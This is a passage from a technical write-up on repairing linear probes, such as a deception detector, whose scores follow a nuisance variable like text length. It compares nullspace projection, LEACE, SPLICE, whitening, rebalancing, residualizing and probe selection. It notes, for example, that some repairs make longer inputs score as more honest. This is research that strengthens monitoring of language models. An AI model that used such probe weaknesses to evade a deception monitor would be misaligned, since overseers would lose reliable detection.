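If a test shows that a probe's score follows a known nuisance variable, the researcher can remove the variable from the activations, change the training data or pick another probe. The two-dimensional example x = T(1, 0) + N(1, 1), where T is deception and N is length, shows what each remedy does. The difference-of-means probe (1, 0) gives the score T + N, and a remedy succeeds if it makes the score a multiple of T.

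### Projecting out a direction

Ablating a direction, or projecting it out, removes the activations' component along it. An obvious direction to ablate is the length probe's weight vector, (0, 1). Ablating it sets x₂ to zero and leaves x₁ unchanged, so the deception score is still T + N. The clean probe (1, −1) now gives T + N as well, because it relied on subtracting x₂ to remove the length in x₁.

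Projecting out the weights of a linear classifier trained to predict the nuisance is the first round of iterative nullspace projection, which *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced. The method then trains another classifier on what remains, projects out its weights, and repeats this until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common value. In the example, the second classifier can still use x₁ = T + N, which is enough to get the length right for 75 percent of the texts. Its weights lie along (1, 0), so the second round sets x₁ to zero too, which completely removes both length and deception.

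High-dimensional data has more room for such losses. Ravfogel and colleagues used 35 rounds to remove gender from word embeddings (vectors that represent single words). A linear classifier separated male-biased from female-biased words with 100 percent accuracy before the removal and 49.3 percent after it. A small nonlinear network still recovered gender with 85.0 percent accuracy, but a linear probe can't use information that only a nonlinear network can extract.

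A theorem in *LEACE* explains why nullspace projection can need so many rounds. A linear map hides N from all linear classifiers if and only if it sends the covariance of the activations with N to zero. For a yes/no nuisance, this covariance is a vector along the encoding direction. Nullspace projection removes read-out vectors instead, so it finishes only when the encoding direction is a linear combination of the vectors it has removed. In the example, this means removing both dimensions.

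Projecting out the encoding direction (1, 1) itself removes N(1, 1) in a single step and turns T(1, 0) into T(0.5, −0.5). The entangled probe's score becomes 0.5T, which no longer depends on length. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposes this method as Mean Projection and compares it with 35 rounds of nullspace projection on gender in word embeddings. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours. The 35 rounds did better on WEAT, a test for biased associations between words. The researchers doubt that the extra rounds removed subtler forms of bias, partly because most of those rounds' effects appeared after linear classifiers had already failed to detect gender.

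### The smallest change that removes length

Many maps send the covariance with N to zero. LEACE, which stands for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the activations least on average:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the mean activation, W is the matrix that whitens the activations (gives all directions variance 1 and no covariance), and W⁺ undoes the whitening. P projects onto the covariance with the nuisance, expressed in whitened coordinates. For a single nuisance variable and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, the formula simplifies to

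r(x) = x − c × n·(x − μ) / (n·c)

where c is the covariance of x with N, and n = Σ⁻¹c is the least-squares probe for N. LEACE therefore uses both vectors for length. It measures the amount of length in a text with the read-out vector n and subtracts that amount along the encoding direction c.

In the example, c = (1, 1), n = (0, 1) and n·c = 1, so r(x) = x − x₂(1, 1) = (T, 0). The entangled probe then scores exactly T with its weights unchanged. The average squared distance between the old and new activations is 2, compared with 2.5 for the orthogonal projection along (1, 1). *LEACE* proves that no linear map with a constant term achieves zero covariance with a smaller average squared change, even if the distance weights some directions more than others.

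### Erasure on correlated data

Zero covariance with length is the wrong goal if length and deception are correlated in the data. Suppose their correlation is 0.8. The covariance of the activations with N is then (1, 1) + 0.8(1, 0) = (1.8, 1), because long texts are also more often deceptive. After this direction is gone, every remaining linear score is a multiple of

x₁ − 1.8x₂ = T − 0.8N

Mean Projection and LEACE both produce this score. Its covariance with length is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, as intended. But regressing the activations on length alone produced the same score in an earlier example, and at a fixed target the score falls as length increases. On balanced texts, its correlation with length is −0.62.

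Measuring the effect of length within each class avoids this. Within each class, deceptive or honest, the average difference between long and short texts lies along (1, 1). Projecting out (1, 1) leaves T, whatever the correlation. Any linear score then has the same average for long and short texts with the same label, at least on the texts used for the estimate.

Ravfogel and colleagues noticed, in data on people's professions, that a linear classifier may still recover gender among the nurses even if none can recover it from the whole dataset. In each round of removing gender information, they therefore trained the gender classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession. Such corrections require labels for both variables and enough texts of each kind in each class. If length moves the activations in different directions in the two classes, the researcher has to remove both directions,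 which may also remove some information about the target.

### Why removal based on a nuisance probe can backfire

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) show in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that removing a nuisance with a trained classifier can make a clean probe worse, because the nuisance classifier also uses target features. They prove this for a favourable case, in which separate features represent the two variables and the nuisance features alone predict the nuisance perfectly. A maximum-margin classifier still puts weight on the target features if they help separate the texts closest to its boundary, because that widens the margin. Projecting out its weights then removes part of the target and mixes the rest with the nuisance.

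The same mixing occurs with a difference-of-means probe in the imbalanced example, where deception shifts the activations by u and length shifts them by an orthogonal vector v. The length probe has weights v + 0.5u, although length moves the activations only along v. Projecting these weights out changes the clean deception score from T to 0.8T − 0.4N. The score did not depend on length before the repair, but it now falls as length increases, so longer inputs are scored as more honest.

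To test this on trained networks, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on texts that all had the same value of the nuisance, so the classifiers had no reason to use it. Nullspace projection should not have affected these classifiers. In a synthetic dataset, the target was whether a sentence contains a number word and the nuisance was sentence length. Accuracy fell to 50 percent at every level of correlation, even zero, and fell faster when the correlation was higher. On MultiNLI, where the nuisance was the presence of negation words, accuracy fell to chance whenever the two variables were correlated. On two sets of tweets, with the author's gender or race as the nuisance, accuracy fell below 60 percent when the variables were correlated.

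Stopping early can also make the classifier depend more on the nuisance. When length and target agreed in 80 percent of the synthetic sentences, accuracy began to drop in the seventh round. By then, changing a sentence's length moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the procedure started. So, as with residualizing, a drop in accuracy after removal is not evidence that the original classifier used the nuisance, although some studies interpret it that way.

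Kumar and colleagues found similar problems with adversarial removal, which trains the representation so that a second classifier can't predict the nuisance. This method reduced the dependence on negation without eliminating it, and brought no significant reduction on the other three datasets. On the synthetic one, it introduced a dependence that ordinary training had avoided. They recommend testing any removal method on a classifier known not to depend on the nuisance, to see whether the method introduces a dependence. Mean Projection and LEACE pass this test in the balanced example, but in the correlated one they pass only if the researcher estimates the direction within classes.

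### Preserving information about the target

In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) try to limit the loss of target information by adding a condition to LEACE. Like LEACE, their method, SPLICE, makes the covariance between the activations and the nuisance zero, but it also keeps the activations' covariance with the target unchanged. Among the maps that meet both conditions, SPLICE uses the one that changes the activations least.

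In the correlated example, the covariance of the activations with deception is (1.8, 0.8). SPLICE preserves it by changing the score of (1, 0) to 5T − 4N, which still has covariance 1.8 with deception and now has none with length. But this is just the LEACE score multiplied by 5. The ratio of the coefficient of N to that of T is still −0.8, so the score still depends on length when deception is held fixed.

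A more general theorem in the same paper shows that if two projections remove the same directions, a linear classifier retrained on either set of activations makes the same predictions, provided that training has a unique solution and doesn't penalize large weights. The choice between SPLICE and LEACE matters only if the researcher keeps the old weights or retrains with a penalty.

In those cases SPLICE often does better. Holstege and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize professors' biographies in data where being a professor correlated with gender, then tested them on data without that correlation. When the training correlation was strong, SPLICE followed by penalized retraining gave higher accuracy than LEACE followed by the same retraining, both overall and for the combination of profession and gender with the lowest accuracy.

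They also edited the last layer of three Llama models, without retraining it, to remove gender stereotypes about professions while keeping factual gender, such as the fact that a waitress is a woman. They measured how much a one-unit increase in a word's factual male score multiplied the odds that the model continues with "he" instead of "she".

| Model | Original | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
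| Llama 2 7B | 15.7 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 16.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.0 | 7.7 | 13.4 |

All the edits greatly reduced the effect of stereotypes. SPLICE kept more of the factual effect than LEACE did in every model, but in the two Llama 2 models it raised that effect by more than half. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that their condition can distort the activations. Someone who has both sets of labels and can retrain a probe will do better by removing the difference measured within classes.

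### Whitening

Whitening the activations by their covariance within each class requires no nuisance labels. A difference-of-means probe on the whitened activations is equivalent to linear discriminant analysis, the covariance correction that Marks and Tegmark use.

In the balanced example with independent noise of variance 1 in each coordinate, this gives the same result as least squares did earlier: weights along (2, −1) and the score 2T + N plus noise. Length counts half as much as deception, whereas in T + N the two counted equally. If the noise has variance σ², the score is

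(1 + σ²)T + σ²N plus noise

Without noise, whitening removes length completely. With a variance of 4, length still counts 80 percent as much as deception.

Removing the probe's remaining dependence on length reduces the separation. With unit noise, the average deceptive text lies 0.82 within-class standard deviations from the midpoint between the classes under (2, −1), but only 0.71 under the clean probe (1, −1). The AUROC falls from 0.88 to 0.84. The original probe (1, 0) also had a separation of 0.71, so replacing it with the clean probe loses only the improvement that whitening would have brought.

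Whitening helps much less when the probe is trained on texts in which length correlates with deception. With a correlation of 0.8 and unit noise, the plain difference of means gives 1.8T + 2.6N plus noise, and the whitened version gives 1.26T + 1.51N. Length (N) still outweighs deception (T) after whitening because length helps to predict the label in these texts, and nothing in the method marks length as unwanted.

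An unreviewed post on an online forum gives a heuristic that uses whitening to choose between two probes. The researcher computes the difference of means, computes it again after projecting out the direction with the most variation within the classes, and measures the cosine between the two vectors. If the cosine is at least 0.80, the researcher uses the first vector, and otherwise the second. The threshold comes from the same experiments that the post uses to support it, which covered two behaviours in four model families. Those experiments also tested whether removing a direction changes the model's behaviour, not whether a probe's score follows a nuisance variable.

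The rule works in the balanced example with unit noise. The direction with the most within-class variation is (1, 1), and removing it leaves (0.5, −0.5), whose score depends only on deception. Its cosine with the original probe is 0.71, so the rule correctly rejects that probe. But in the imbalanced example with isotropic noise, the two vectors are u + 0.5v and u. Their cosine is 0.89, so the rule wrongly keeps the probe that follows length.

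### Rebalancing the training texts

Rebalancing removes the correlation from the training data instead of the activations. The researcher drops or reweights texts until long ones are equally common in both classes. In the imbalanced example, this removes the term 0.5N from the score. Klein found the same effect in synthetic data that encoded the target and nuisance in directions that didn't overlap. Every standard probe's nuisance shift was about 0.75 when the two variables agreed in 90 percent of the training examples, and about 0 when they agreed in half.

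Rebalancing does nothing in the two-dimensional example, where the texts are already balanced but the encoding directions overlap. Erasure can help in such cases. On Klein's balanced restaurant reviews, projecting out the within-class food differences lowered the food shift of a logistic service probe on Qwen from 0.13 to 0.02.

Rebalancing also leaves less data to learn from. If 2,000 texts have two equally common classes and the label agrees with the nuisance variable in 90 percent of them, only 200 texts go against the correlation. Dropping texts until all four combinations of label and nuisance value are equally common leaves 400. Reweighting keeps every text but gives those in the common combinations less weight, so the total is worth about 720 equally weighted texts. At 99 percent agreement, dropping texts leaves 40, and reweighting leaves the equivalent of about 80.

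With logistic regression, reweighting may have no effect. If the training texts are perfectly separable, logistic regression without a penalty converges to the maximum-margin separator, which depends on where the texts closest to the boundary lie, not on how much weight each text has. Dropping texts or using a heavier penalty avoids this problem. Where such texts can be written, it is better to include answers that break an instruction, as von Klinski and colleagues did, because this adds conflicting examples instead of discarding agreeing ones.

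### Residualizing the label

A researcher can also leave the activations unchanged, regress the label on the nuisance, and train the probe to predict the part of the label that the regression doesn't explain. *Molecules Meet Language* uses this method on a network trained on 635,522 molecules written as strings of tokens. The probes predict 15 chemical properties, and the nuisances are the string's length, the number of branch tokens, the number of ring tokens, and the variety of tokens.

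The probes kept much of their accuracy, with an average R² of 0.70 for the original properties and 0.57 for the residualized ones. For the share of carbon atoms with only single bonds, R² fell from 0.90 to 0.83. For the number of atoms other than hydrogen, whose rank correlation with string length was 0.98, R² fell from 0.98 to 0.66. The activations therefore contain information about these properties beyond the four nuisances. Since a molecule with more atoms needs a longer string, the regression probably removed some real information about size as well.

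Residualizing also reduced the cosines between the property probes and the nuisance probes. The researchers took each property's largest absolute cosine with any nuisance probe and compared the median with that of random directions. The median was far above the random level before residualizing and still above it afterwards, so they conclude that the directions still partly overlap.

The remaining cosines don't show that the new scores follow the nuisances. In the correlated example without noise, the residualized label is T − 0.8N, and a least-squares probe predicts it exactly with the weights (1, −1.8). These weights have a cosine of −0.87 with the length probe (0, 1), although the score is uncorrelated with length in these texts. The score does depend on length when the target is held fixed, which is the same failure as with pooled erasure.

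Residualizing the label makes it uncorrelated with length, but the probe's score is only an estimate of that label, and its errors can still depend on length. If deception and length are already uncorrelated, the regression removes nothing, so the probe trains on the same label and its score stays as entangled as before. *Molecules Meet Language* uses the residualized labels only for diagnosis and takes its directions for changing molecules from probes for the original properties.

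### Choosing among probes

Since equally accurate probes can differ greatly in how much they follow a nuisance, researchers can also train many and choose one that follows it less. Klein compared several rules for choosing, all using development data (labelled texts kept apart from the training and test sets). The usual rule is to choose the probe with the highest AUROC. One alternative is to choose the probe with the highest conflict accuracy, which is the AUROC on texts where following the nuisance gives the wrong label. This rule needs nuisance labels but no edited texts.

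Klein also added erased probes to the candidates. These are logistic regressions trained after projecting out the differences that the nuisance makes within each target class. The table shows the nuisance shifts on test texts for probes trained at 90 percent agreement.

| Target and nuisance | Model | Highest AUROC | Highest conflict accuracy | Highest conflict accuracy, erased probes included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
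| Service, food | Qwen | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Service, food | Gemma | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Occupation, gender | Qwen | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Occupation, gender | Gemma | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Sentiment, negation | Qwen | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Sentiment, negation | Gemma | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Sentiment, first person | Qwen | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Sentiment, first person | Gemma | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

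Choosing the probe with the highest conflict accuracy reduced the shift wherever it had been large. It lowered the AUROC by at most 0.012, averaged over three training samples. When the candidates included erased probes, the probe chosen was always an erased one, and the average AUROC fell by at most 0.007. Choosing the probe with the least leakage (dependence on the nuisance within each class) was less reliable and increased the shift for negation.

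Most of the improvement came from erasure. Klein compared an ordinary logistic probe with an erased one, each tuned for AUROC alone. On Qwen, erasure reduced the gender shift of the occupation score from 0.22 to 0.07, and the two AUROCs differed by only 0.001. For restaurant reviews on the same model, erasure reduced the food shift from 0.83 to 0.34, which is still a third of the gap between good and bad service.

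Sampling error may explain part of what remains. At 90 percent agreement, a training sample of 2,000 texts contains only about 100 of each conflicting kind, so the estimated within-class differences are noisy. Editing the food opinion in a review may also change the activations in a way that doesn't match the average difference between reviews that praise the food and reviews that criticize it.

Accuracy fell more for toxicity probes, where the nuisance was mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people. On Qwen, choosing probes by conflict accuracy, with erased probes among the candidates, lowered the shift from 0.43 to 0.15 and the AUROC by 0.034. With standard probes that read only the last token, the shift fell from 0.67 to 0.09, but the AUROC fell by 0.156.

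These losses of accuracy are partly due to the test data, in which the nuisance agreed with the target as often as in training, so a probe that used the nuisance had an advantage. The whitened probe trained on correlated texts, whose score is 1.26T + 1.51N, shows how large this advantage can be. On texts with the same correlation, its separation is 1.57 standard deviations, compared with 0.71 for the clean probe. On balanced texts its separation is only 0.63, so the clean probe detects deception better there. A researcher who expects the correlation to change should therefore also measure the loss of accuracy on balanced texts.

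Selection can't produce a probe better than the best candidate, and selecting on conflict accuracy alone can favour a probe whose score follows the nuisance in reverse. However a probe is repaired, it still needs a fixed-target test on new texts, because the guarantees in the table hold only for the texts used to fit the remedy.

| Remedy | Labels needed | What it guarantees | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
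| Nullspace projection | Nuisance | After enough rounds, no linear classifier can predict the nuisance | Early rounds can leave the score unchanged or make a clean probe worse, and later ones can destroy the target |
| Mean Projection or LEACE on all texts | Nuisance | Every linear score has zero covariance with the nuisance | If target and nuisance are correlated, the score depends on the nuisance in reverse at a fixed target |
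| SPLICE | Target and nuisance | Zero covariance with the nuisance and unchanged covariance with the target | The same reversed dependence, sometimes on a larger scale |
| Erasing within-class differences | Target and nuisance | The nuisance makes no difference to the average score at a fixed target | Few conflicting texts make the estimate noisy, and with none it is impossible |
| Whitening | Target | The largest gap between classes relative to the spread within them | Keeps any dependence on the nuisance that improves the separation |
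| Rebalancing | Target and nuisance | Target and nuisance are uncorrelated in training | Overlapping encoding directions still mix them, and less data remains |
| Residualizing the label | Target and nuisance | The new label is uncorrelated with the nuisance | The score can still depend on the nuisance |
| Choosing by conflict accuracy | Target and nuisance | The best ranking of conflicting development texts among the candidates | All candidates may be entangled, or the winner may follow the nuisance in reverse |
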